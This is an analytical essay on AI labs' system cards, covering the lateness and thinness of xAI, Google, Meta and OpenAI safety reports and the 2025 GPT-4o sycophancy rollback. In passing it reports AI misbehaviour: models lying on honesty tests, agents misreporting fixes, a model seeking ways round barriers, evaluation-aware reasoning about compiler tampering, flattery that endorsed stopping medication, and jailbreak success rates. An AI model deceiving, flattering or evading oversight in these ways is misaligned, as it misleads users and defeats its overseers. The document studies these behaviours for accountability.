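| CyBench | Success on 40 hacking challenges, without hints | 43% | – |

MASK, a 1,000-question honesty test, puts a model in situations where it would benefit from lying, then asks in a neutral setting what it believes and compares the answers. Grok 4 contradicted its stated belief 43% of the time, even though xAI had instructed it to be honest. xAI wrote that its instructions "sharply" reduce deception but did not publish the rate without them, so readers cannot tell how much they help.

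The biology results were the most worrying. xAI wrote that Grok 4's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", but cautioned that the tests measure knowledge and that a high score does not necessarily mean more risk. xAI used only the text questions from the virology test, so the comparison with experts is rough if the human baseline also covers questions with images. Because of these scores, xAI added filters that block detailed help with critical steps towards biological weapons, and similar filters for chemical weapons.

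This answered one of Marks's questions, because the tests had called for extra safeguards. But xAI did not say when it added the filters. They may have been in place from the first day, or the public may have used a model with expert-level virology skills for weeks without them. The card doesn't resolve this, because its results are for the versions "now available" in August. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse to the system prompt only in late August. Like parts of the o1 card, the Grok 4 card therefore probably describes a different system from the one people used at launch.

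xAI also left out several things that a longer card would normally cover:

- It did not test for help with radiological or nuclear weapons. Its reasons were that governments restrict the relevant information and that the materials are hard to get.
- It cited "third-party testing" for its conclusion that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but gave neither the tester's name nor the results.
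- It did not mention the searches for Musk's opinions. Its test for political bias compares answers to mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a model that consults one man's posts could still do well on it.

xAI listed only broad categories of training data, such as public internet data and data from users or contractors. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data, and xAI has since gone to court over the issue.

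### The risk policy

xAI met the Seoul deadline for a safety framework only with a draft, dated 10 February 2025, which it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. The draft therefore covered none of the models that xAI was selling or building at the time, and if work on Grok 4 had already begun by February, it did not cover Grok 4 either.

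The deadline passed on 10 May with no update. Three days later, *XAI Safety Report Missing* (2025) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had drawn attention to the lapse. xAI published the finished policy on 20 August, 102 days late and on the date shown on the Grok 4 card. In the meantime, it had launched its most powerful model with only the draft policy in place.

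The new policy from xAI (2025) set numerical limits, so it was at least possible to check compliance. To be released, a model had to lie on less than half of MASK questions and answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted" queries, which are dangerous requests it should refuse. Grok 4 met the first limit, lying on 43% of MASK questions. Since xAI published the limit and the score together, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the limit before or after seeing the score.

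AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and I think this is right. In its card, xAI gave the example of a rogue AI that copies itself out of the company's control. Such an AI would need to manipulate people and hack systems, and a question-and-answer test of honesty is weak evidence about that danger. Even if the test matters because a model that lies readily is harder to supervise, a limit that allows lying almost half the time is very loose. AI Lab Watch also complained that xAI did not say whether Grok 4 met the second limit. The refusal results suggest that it did, if the requests in that test resemble the restricted queries in the policy.

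### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, on 28 August 2025, eight days after the date of the new policy. AI Lab Watch noticed that the release broke the policy, and The Information reported in the week of 29 September that company documents bore this out. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

xAI had apparently treated a coding agent as not covered by the MASK limit, its rule on dishonesty. AI Lab Watch correctly replied that the policy's wording made no exception for what a model can do or what people use it for.

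The exception has some justification, since MASK tests whether a chatbot will say something it believes to be false under pressure, and programming tools seldom face that kind of pressure. But coding agents can be dishonest in other ways, such as reporting that they fixed a fault they never touched. xAI later built a test for this, and reported in July 2026 that Grok 4.5's accounts of its own work were fully true 84% of the time. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, it could have revised the policy before the launch and explained why.

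### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.3

xAI's next two cards were more punctual. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, the company wrote that it had evaluated the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, which is also the launch date in a copy of xAI's news page kept by Longterm Wiki. xAI reused the refusal test from the earlier cards, so readers can compare the models, although every request in that test is a single message and many jailbreaks work over a longer conversation.

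xAI seems to have published the model card for Grok 4.20 late. It opened the model to outside developers on 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. The lag was 28 days if AI CERTs has the launch date right and the April document was the first version. One of the model's identifiers includes the digits "0309", which fits a launch around 9 or 10 March.

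It is unclear whether Grok 4.3 had its own system card. According to *Grok (xAI)*, xAI retired the original Grok 4 on 15 May 2026 and redirected its users to Grok 4.3. Products built on Grok 4 were then running on a different model from the one described in the Grok 4 card.

By the end of 2025 the company also had a new policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which xAI (2025) said complied with California's new law. xAI (2026) revised it on 30 June 2026 and took some of its terms from the European Union's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, Mistral in Europe and xAI, the only American company to fail.

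### Grok 4.5: six days without a card

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, 2026; Axios, *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*, 2026). In a trade-press article, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, Park (2026) reported that the model came without a system card and that there were "no safety benchmarks of any kind".

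SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch, so Park was right that the model launched without a card, but it has one now. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported that customers in the European Union could not use the model at first and expected access in mid-July. SpaceXAI may have timed the card for the European release, though the dates could match by coincidence.

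The Grok 4.5 card has 22 pages, three times as many as Grok 4's. xAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to describe the model's capabilities, and about ten pages compare Grok 4.5 with rivals on programming, office work and research. The safety results take up roughly the last eight pages. xAI stated that, unless noted otherwise, it had tested the version it released, whereas OpenAI had not made clear whether it had done so with o1.

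Two of the safety results look very different from those of the year before, but xAI also changed how it reported them. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, within the range of Grok 4's two scores. xAI described such scores as "superhuman" in 2025 and as "solid but sub-threshold" in 2026, and the 2026 card gives neither the threshold nor the human experts' score. The reported rate of lying fell from 43% to 0.67%, but the figures are not comparable because xAI had switched to a modified version of MASK that no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The card gives no score on the original test.

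xAI revised the card on 20 July. The first version had shown Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 0.0% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 80.4% for Grok 4.5. A footnote explained that Anthropic's models had refused the task. xAI had tested its own model with the safeguards off, so it was comparing one company's ability with another company's refusals. In SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), Opus 4.8 has 78.1%, taken from Anthropic's own card.

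The revision seems to have introduced a new mistake. It changed the scores on a web-research test from 85.3% to 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and from 84.8% to 40.7% for Opus 4.8. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers, because the new scores are identical to those for an unrelated database test on the previous page, and xAI restored the old ones in its next card. The test measures ability, not safety, but the error is a reason to be careful with figures that outsiders cannot reproduce.

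### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

xAI gave 12 August 2026 as the date on which Grok 4.6 went on sale in the European Union, in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it had updated for the new model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* nevertheless says that xAI had again shipped a model without a card. Unless xAI put an earlier date on a card that it published later, Forkast was wrong this time.

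Five days after the launch, xAI corrected several results, including those for hacking requests, self-harm and lying. Its changelog lists the affected tests but not the old figures, so only readers who saved the first version can tell how large the errors were.

The corrected results are mixed. Standard jailbreaks succeeded against Grok 4.6 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but attacks from the academic StrongReject set succeeded 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5%. Grok 4.6 also lied more often on the modified MASK test, at 1.90% compared with 0.67%, though the rate remained low. xAI published these worse numbers beside the better ones, which suggests that the card was not purely an advertisement.

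xAI also wrote that outside evaluators had tested Grok 4.6 without restrictions and had corroborated its own findings on hacking. It thanked 14 partners by name at the end of the card, mostly for running benchmarks of programming, engineering and office work, but did not say which of them, if any, had done the hacking tests. The Grok 4 card had the same gap a year earlier.

The Grok 4.7 launch page from Cursor, the programming-tool company that helps xAI train its models, lists an official model card covering capabilities and safeguards.

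| Model | Public access | Date on the card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 (trade press) | 7 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

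## Cards too brief to check

A system card can appear on launch day and still contain too little for an outsider to check. Samadi considers a card serious when an outside reader can follow the path from a behaviour the developer measured to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the risk that remains. To do that for a single claim, a reader needs seven things:

- the test, described closely enough to see what it covers and what it misses;
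- the version tested, because the public may be using a different one;
- the score as an absolute figure, such as 12 failures in 400 attempts;
- a comparison with an earlier model, a rival's model or human experts;
- the threshold for concern, meaning the result at which the developer would add safeguards or hold the model back;
- who ran the test, since a developer has an interest in good results;
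- the misbehaviour observed, including incidents that no score captures.

Not every test needs all seven items. For example, readers don't need the threshold if a model gets every question on a hard virology test wrong. But when a card omits most of the items for most of its claims, readers have only the developer's opinion to go on.

The table applies the list to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to the full card OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

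| What the reader needs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Five safety tests, each described in a phrase | 1,810 attacks using hidden instructions, among many others |
| Version tested | Exact for performance, vague for safety | For harmful answers, the model without the product's filters |
| Score | Only the change from an older model | 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
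| Comparison | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Threshold | None | "Critical" for cybersecurity, which Astra reached |
| Who ran it | Google's own teams | OpenAI, and Gray Swan for the hidden instructions |
| Misbehaviour | Refusing too often, a preachy tone | Looked for a way round barriers in 19% of runs |

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Kahn and Nolan put the Gemini card at six pages, though its page numbers run to seven. In it, Google published results for "some" of its internal safety tests, five in all, and described one only as an automated evaluation of its safety policies across several languages.

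The card gives each result only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's policies fell by 3.6% in text conversations and by 4.2% when the model answered questions about images. Google called these changes absolute, so they should be percentage points. The drop in text violations could therefore be from 4% of tests to 0.4%, or from 30% to 26.4%. A business choosing a model for a children's homework app would treat those two cases very differently.

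Absolute figures from outside testers are more useful. The research group FAR.AI asked several models to argue for harmful things such as mass murder and torture. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade 35% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost every time, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. Google's one-line descriptions don't show whether its own tests included such requests.

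Google was much more precise about performance than about safety. It compared Gemini with five rival models on twelve benchmarks, gave the exact identifier of the version it had run, and explained which scores came from a single attempt. The safety table includes no rival models and refers only to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". A footnote in a later edition of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, changed the meaning of that name by renaming the March model "Experimental" and using "Preview" for the version of 6 May.

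For the tests that informed its decision to release the model, Google reported "low violation rates" without giving numbers. It hid the test prompts from the model's developers so that they could not train the model to pass, which justifies withholding the prompts but not the scores. The only safety limitations it listed were faults of excessive caution, in that Gemini sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google also left out the results of adversarial testing, as Kevin Bankston pointed out.

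### What Wildeford and Woodside objected to

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), published two days after the card, summarised the objections of two policy specialists. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said it was impossible to verify Google's public commitments on safety from so little information, published weeks after launch. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, questioned whether Google was committed to timely reports. Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. It had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and said only that a report on it was "coming soon". Woodside hoped this meant Google would publish more often and include models the public could not yet use.

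Both men were disappointed that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's own policy on severe risks. The surviving copy does name the framework in a list of the kinds of test Google ran, although Google may have added that line after the two men read the card. Either way, the card gives no results from tests under the framework, so their complaint stands.

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, the second version of the policy had been in force since 4 February 2025. Google therefore already had thresholds and could have stated in a few lines how close Gemini 2.5 Pro came to each.

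The model came fairly close to Google's threshold for hacking. *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes a later edition of the card in which Google disclosed that the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold". Google thought it possible that a revised version would reach the actual threshold within months, so it was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. The model had not yet reached that threshold, and Google may not have had this result on 16 April. But companies that ran their own servers had a practical reason to want the warning, and there was no hint of it in the first card.

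### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models the same month. Kahn and Nolan reported that the models' card was similar in length and detail to Google's, and that AI safety experts criticised it too.

Unlike Google with Gemini, Meta published Llama 4's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Outsiders can therefore test the exact version Meta released and produce some of the missing scores. This makes a brief card less of an obstacle for researchers, but not for a small business that lacks the skill or hardware for testing.

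Open weights also make some lines of the checklist more important. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals, so scores that depend on those refusals do not show what a determined user could get out of it. A card for an open model needs results with the safeguards removed. It also needs to be complete at launch, since Meta cannot recall downloaded copies if a later test goes badly.

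### Why length is a weak measure

The Astra card is long, but the details that make a claim checkable can be brief. A reader who doubts that Astra resists hidden instructions better than its predecessor can find the number of attacks, the outside tester and both models' scores, all of which would fit in a paragraph. xAI's first card for Grok 4 had seven pages, about as many as Google's, and included absolute scores on named public tests, some beside human experts' results. It had serious gaps of its own, but outsiders could at least dispute its figures.

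Observers have compared cards by page count, giving 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's report on Gemini 3. These counts cover different kinds of material, so they don't show that Anthropic disclosed twelve times as much as Google. Anthropic's document covers two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Gemini count seems to include only Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which deals with severe risks, and not the separate model card, where Google reports its everyday safety results.

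Length can be a poor basis for comparing system cards, even from the same company. Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude 4 card had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Only about two of those pages covered outside evaluations, so the extra length gave readers little information about who else had tested the model.

Gemini 4 Argon, with its 14-page card and 217-page safety report, is the clearest case. Mowshowitz called the report frustrating because it often gave scores he could not interpret.

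The report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, and he also accused Google of picking whichever model Argon beat. He wrote that the clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The choice of model can change how a result looks. If Argon scored 80 on a hypothetical test, 3.8 Flash 85 and 3.1 Pro 70, a table with only 3.1 Pro would show a gain of ten points, and one with only 3.8 Flash would show a loss of five.

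Mowshowitz also thought the report's table of capability thresholds was sloppy and confusing. The model card states that adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but a reader who does not know those thresholds learns only that Google decided to launch.

The page counts give some support to his complaint that the report often concentrates on the wrong details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* devotes 15 pages to its assessment of harmful manipulation and seven to that of cybersecurity, although cybersecurity was one of the areas in which Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching a critical threshold. A later part on safeguards returns to hacking, so the imbalance is smaller than these figures suggest.

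Still, the Argon documents were a large improvement on the April 2025 card. Google named the thresholds that Argon might be approaching, including one for biological weapons and one for evading human oversight. It also reported evidence that casts doubt on its own results. Argon recognised far more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Mowshowitz quotes a passage of its reasoning in which it decides not to tamper with a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. These details allowed readers to ask how much this affected the scores, and Mowshowitz found evidence in both directions.

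Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint almost a year earlier. He wrote in *Gemini 3* that Google's safety report for Gemini 3 repeatedly "hides the football", meaning that it withheld key information or made it hard to understand.

### The case for short cards

Google DeepMind summarises its test results in its model cards and puts the full versions in its safety reports. The summaries are useful because most people who build a product on a model will not spend hours reading its safety documents, and those who stop early miss any warnings that come later. The Astra card, at 28,000 words, takes about two hours to read at a normal speed.

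A short card should also be quicker to write and approve, and might have cut much of the 87-day wait for GPT-4o's card. Still, Google took 22 days to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was only six or seven pages long.

A card doesn't need to be long to satisfy critics of brief cards. In a remark quoted on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman wished that companies would report their evaluation results and explain how they interpret them. He also wanted testers to work harder at drawing out a model's full abilities, and firm accountability, but acknowledged that those would require more of companies. A developer that has already run a test can publish the score, the comparison and the threshold in three lines.

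A short card is enough if it links to a report that is public on the same day and covers the same version. The card itself should state which thresholds the model reached or might have reached, and the worst misbehaviour seen in testing, because many people will read nothing else. Argon's documents come close to this standard, despite their faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card did not, because it referred readers to a technical report that Google published 62 days later.

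Small updates can have even shorter cards, as long as they describe what changed. Google's 2026 cards show how this can go wrong. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called that model's card "thin". Google DeepMind still gave the card's safety scores as changes from an earlier model, as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards for Google's faster, cheaper Flash models have a different problem. For more on known limitations, the Gemini 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and the chain continues through the 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash cards to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

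Someone checking a model from September 2026 therefore has to open five more documents, the last of which describes a larger model from November 2025. The cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash all say, in the same words, that Google has "recently strengthened" its protections against severe risks. Google updated these cards on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September, and a reader cannot tell whether it strengthened the protections once or three times. The 3.8 card introduces its acceptable use section as covering Gemini 3.7 Flash, apparently because someone copied the text without changing the number. Linking to an older card keeps the new one short, but it works only if someone has checked that the older text is still true of the new model.

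## Changes to models already in use: the GPT-4o personality updates

A system card goes out of date when the developer changes the model but keeps its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had published no safety results for that version, and the GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, described an older one.

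### How a model changes under the same name

Further training is the deepest kind of change. OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and reward signals score them. These signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and changing their relative weights changes how the model behaves. Staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one new model, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

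A developer can also change a model's behavior by rewriting the default instructions it receives before every conversation, which needs no training and takes effect almost at once. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A developer can also point an existing name at a different version of the model. Outside programmers who asked OpenAI's API for "chatgpt-4o-latest" always got the newest version. By August 2026, one name could refer to two versions on the same day. OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in two other products. The card for the new versions, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them from the old ones by month.

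Even a change of settings can matter. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its two lower levels. By mistake, it also shortened the "Extended" level, which users choose for more careful answers. It restored that level on 4 February and explained the error in its notes.

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024 and updated the model in ChatGPT on 12 August, so the card was current for four days at most. The company told users that people tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed because measuring such changes was still a research problem. The release notes list five more updates by the end of April 2025. Nobody outside the company could tell which of the card's scores still applied.

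### Three updates in early 2025

| Update to GPT-4o | How OpenAI announced it | What it told users | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Release note dated the same day | Knowledge up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better at images, maths and science; more emoji | None |
| 27 March | Post on X and release note dated the same day | Better at coding and detailed instructions; fewer emoji | None |
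| 25 April | Post by Sam Altman and release note, a day after the rollout began | Better at saving memories and solving science problems; "more proactive" in conversation | None |

OpenAI's January note named five academic benchmarks on which GPT-4o had improved but did not give the scores. The March note relied partly on early testers' impressions, under the heading "Fuzzy" improvements. Willison (2025) was frustrated that OpenAI had announced what sounded like a significant upgrade in a single tweet, though the company's help page now has a longer entry with the same date. He pointed out that the updated model had just taken second place on LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, behind Gemini 2.5. That week, Google had not yet published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o's card covered a version from the previous summer.

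Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduces Altman's post of 25 April, which contains little more than the headline's claim. OpenAI later wrote that it had not "proactively" announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. The second admission is more accurate, because users could learn that the model had changed but not that it had become more likely to agree with them.

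The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that one person on Reddit said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the default instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The faulty model was therefore in use for four or five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

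OpenAI attributed the flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked harmless. It mainly suspected a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

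A safety report on the April update would probably have missed the problem, because OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for flattery. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, while it used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress and did not usually block a release over them. The scores looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A published report could still have helped by showing readers that OpenAI had not tested for flattery, even though its staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

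### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" but was delighted by the much fuller account that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

In the second post OpenAI made two promises that outsiders can at least partly check. It said it would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and explain known limitations. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also added flattery tests to its pre-launch process.

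OpenAI did not promise a system card or published scores for ordinary updates. In the same post, OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in cards "for big new launches". A release note with an honest paragraph on limitations would therefore satisfy the promise.

### Later updates checked against the promise

OpenAI's record for the first weeks is mixed. On 7 June 2025 it updated ChatGPT's voice mode and warned that the new version might vary unexpectedly in pitch and could still produce sounds resembling advertisements or background music. This is the kind of explanation it had promised. But it had also released a new version of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week before 6 June, and the model release notes first mention that version in the entry on its withdrawal. OpenAI did catch this fault with its own tools, and withdrew the version because automated monitoring had detected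 a rise in flagged content.

On 15 August 2025, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5, which it had released earlier that month, after users complained that the model was too formal. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the announcement on X, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, the fault that had embarrassed it in April. But OpenAI gave no scores, did not describe the tests and mentioned no limitations, so users could not check the result.

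OpenAI published figures for that version ten weeks later, on 27 October, in a supplement to the GPT-5 card, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). By then it had updated the model again, on 3 October, to respond better to people in distress. The supplement compares the August and October versions on two new tests. One checks for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version gave acceptable answers 50.7% of the time on the first test and 27.3% on the second. The October version scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

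These figures don't prove that the warmer personality did any harm. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly, which biases them against the older version. It did not score the GPT-5 of early August, so the personality change may have worsened the results, improved them or had no effect. The tests also did not exist when the August version came out. The figures do show that a company can be right about flattery while its model has a serious related weakness that nobody has yet measured.

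The supplement also shows that the rate of made-up answers on 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52% with the October version. OpenAI put this result in a table without comment. Its release note of 3 October described the better handling of distress but omitted the increase in made-up answers.

By 2026 OpenAI was regularly announcing tone changes in its release notes, in a few sentences each. In February it said that GPT-5.2 Instant's answers would be "more measured and grounded", and in March that it had cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Neither note lists a limitation. The notes may also be incomplete. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI uses a "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant as a baseline, but the notes have an entry only for 28 May, which may be the same version.

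### The GPT-5.1 addendum

OpenAI documented the GPT-5.1 update in a four-page addendum, published on 12 November 2025. Although GPT-5.1 had a new number, OpenAI presented its two models, Instant and Thinking, as the next versions of those already in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran its usual tests and the two new ones from October, and compared each model with its predecessor.

| Acceptable answers | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
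|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, as scored in October | 50.7% | 97.6% | – |
| Emotional reliance, as scored in November | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Mental health, as scored in October | 27.3% | 92.6% | – |
| Mental health, as scored in November | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |

OpenAI called the drops in GPT-5.1 Instant's scores slight, but its bad answers on emotional reliance nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5% of these difficult cases. Its bad answers on mental health roughly doubled, while GPT-5.1 Thinking's mental health score rose from 46.6% to 68.4%.

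The table also shows why a developer needs to retest the old version of a model when it releases an update. The August model's score for emotional reliance changed by 18 points between the two documents, which appeared 16 days apart, although the model itself had not changed. OpenAI had warned that the tests were new and might change. GPT-5.1's 94.5% and the October document's figure for the August version come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

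OpenAI also published early evidence from real use, which it had gathered by giving the new models to a small share of users. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test but better in real conversations, with high statistical confidence. For the Instant model, both measures pointed to a decline, although the real-use result was uncertain. OpenAI said it was investigating.

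For safeguards, OpenAI relied on the GPT-5 card. It continued to treat the models as High risk for biological and chemical weapons, without new scores, and ruled out a High rating for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement based on tests of "near-final checkpoints". This approach is reasonable if the models changed little, and OpenAI was open about which versions it had tested. But OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), written for GPT-5.2 a month later, refers readers to both earlier documents, which makes the chain of references longer.

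The GPT-5.1 addendum gives no score for flattery, although OpenAI had promised to test for it and described the Instant model as more conversational. OpenAI also released that model knowing that its results on emotional reliance had worsened, which was one of the concerns the company had raised when it withdrew the April update. The release did not break OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad results, because the company never said how bad they would have to be. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell from the addendum whether the promise had any effect.

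### Same-day reports in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to document some updates more fully. It published its August card for the new GPT-5.6 models on the day of the change. In it, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, and that it had seen no such decline in trials with real users. The card for the next change, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on hallucination and on deceiving users, two of the problems that had not usually blocked a launch before April 2025.

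On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the ChatGPT model for users on the free plan or the cheap Go plan, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI published an addendum the same day and admitted that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of its measures, though fewer than the August model. It showed the error rates only in a chart. Scores on its main health test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version from 27.2 to 22.8. The technology site Mixed objected that OpenAI had given no example conversations and no comparison to show that flattery had decreased.

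In almost the reverse of April 2025, OpenAI disclosed the update's drawbacks on the first day but did not document its benefit. It also launched a model that hallucinated more than the one it replaced, eighteen months after promising to treat hallucination as a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI may have judged that clearer answers were worth a small loss of accuracy, but the promise states no limit, so OpenAI is free to decide either way.

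### Grok's default instructions

xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 show how much a few lines of text can do. The company blamed the default instructions for the MechaHitler episode, and when it rewrote Grok 4's instructions days later, it published the new wording.

By publishing its new instructions, xAI was in one respect more open than OpenAI, whose notes on the GPT-5.2 personality describe the intended effect but omit the text. Anyone can read xAI's instructions and check them for problems. But xAI did not publish scores from before and after the change, and readers cannot work those out from the wording. The Grok 4 card has the same weakness, since its 43% rate of lying applies only to a model instructed to be honest and would no longer apply if that instruction were removed.

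### How large a change needs a new report

A developer's own view of how large a change is does not reliably show whether it needs a system card, since OpenAI thought the April update was subtle. The model's name is also a poor guide. GPT-5.1 got a system card addendum, while the January 2025 update, which gave GPT-4o seven more months of knowledge, got a release note. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for new testing when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and flattery is not an ability in that sense. California's SB 53 uses the phrase "substantially modified", which leaves it similarly unclear which updates count.

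A more promising rule would be to run the same tests on the old and new versions and publish a report whenever a score changes by more than chance would explain. GPT-6 Luna's score on OpenAI's mental-health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68, and the new score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.37. The drop of 3.05 is 2.2 times that, above the usual threshold of two, so the decline is probably real.

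Most updates would trigger this rule, even if the model had not changed. If a company compares two versions on 30 independent scores, and each has a 5% chance of crossing the limit by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 79%. Publishing the whole table of scores with every update would be simpler and would let readers see which scores moved.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it ran safety tests on each candidate model before an update, so the extra work is writing up the results and getting them approved. Attacks by human testers and evaluations by outside bodies take far more work, and a company could reasonably save them for big launches. OpenAI did something similar with o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, when it referred users to the o3 card because, it said, the underlying model was the same. That is fair for questions of tone, but less so for hacking or biology,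 where more thinking time may let a model solve harder problems.

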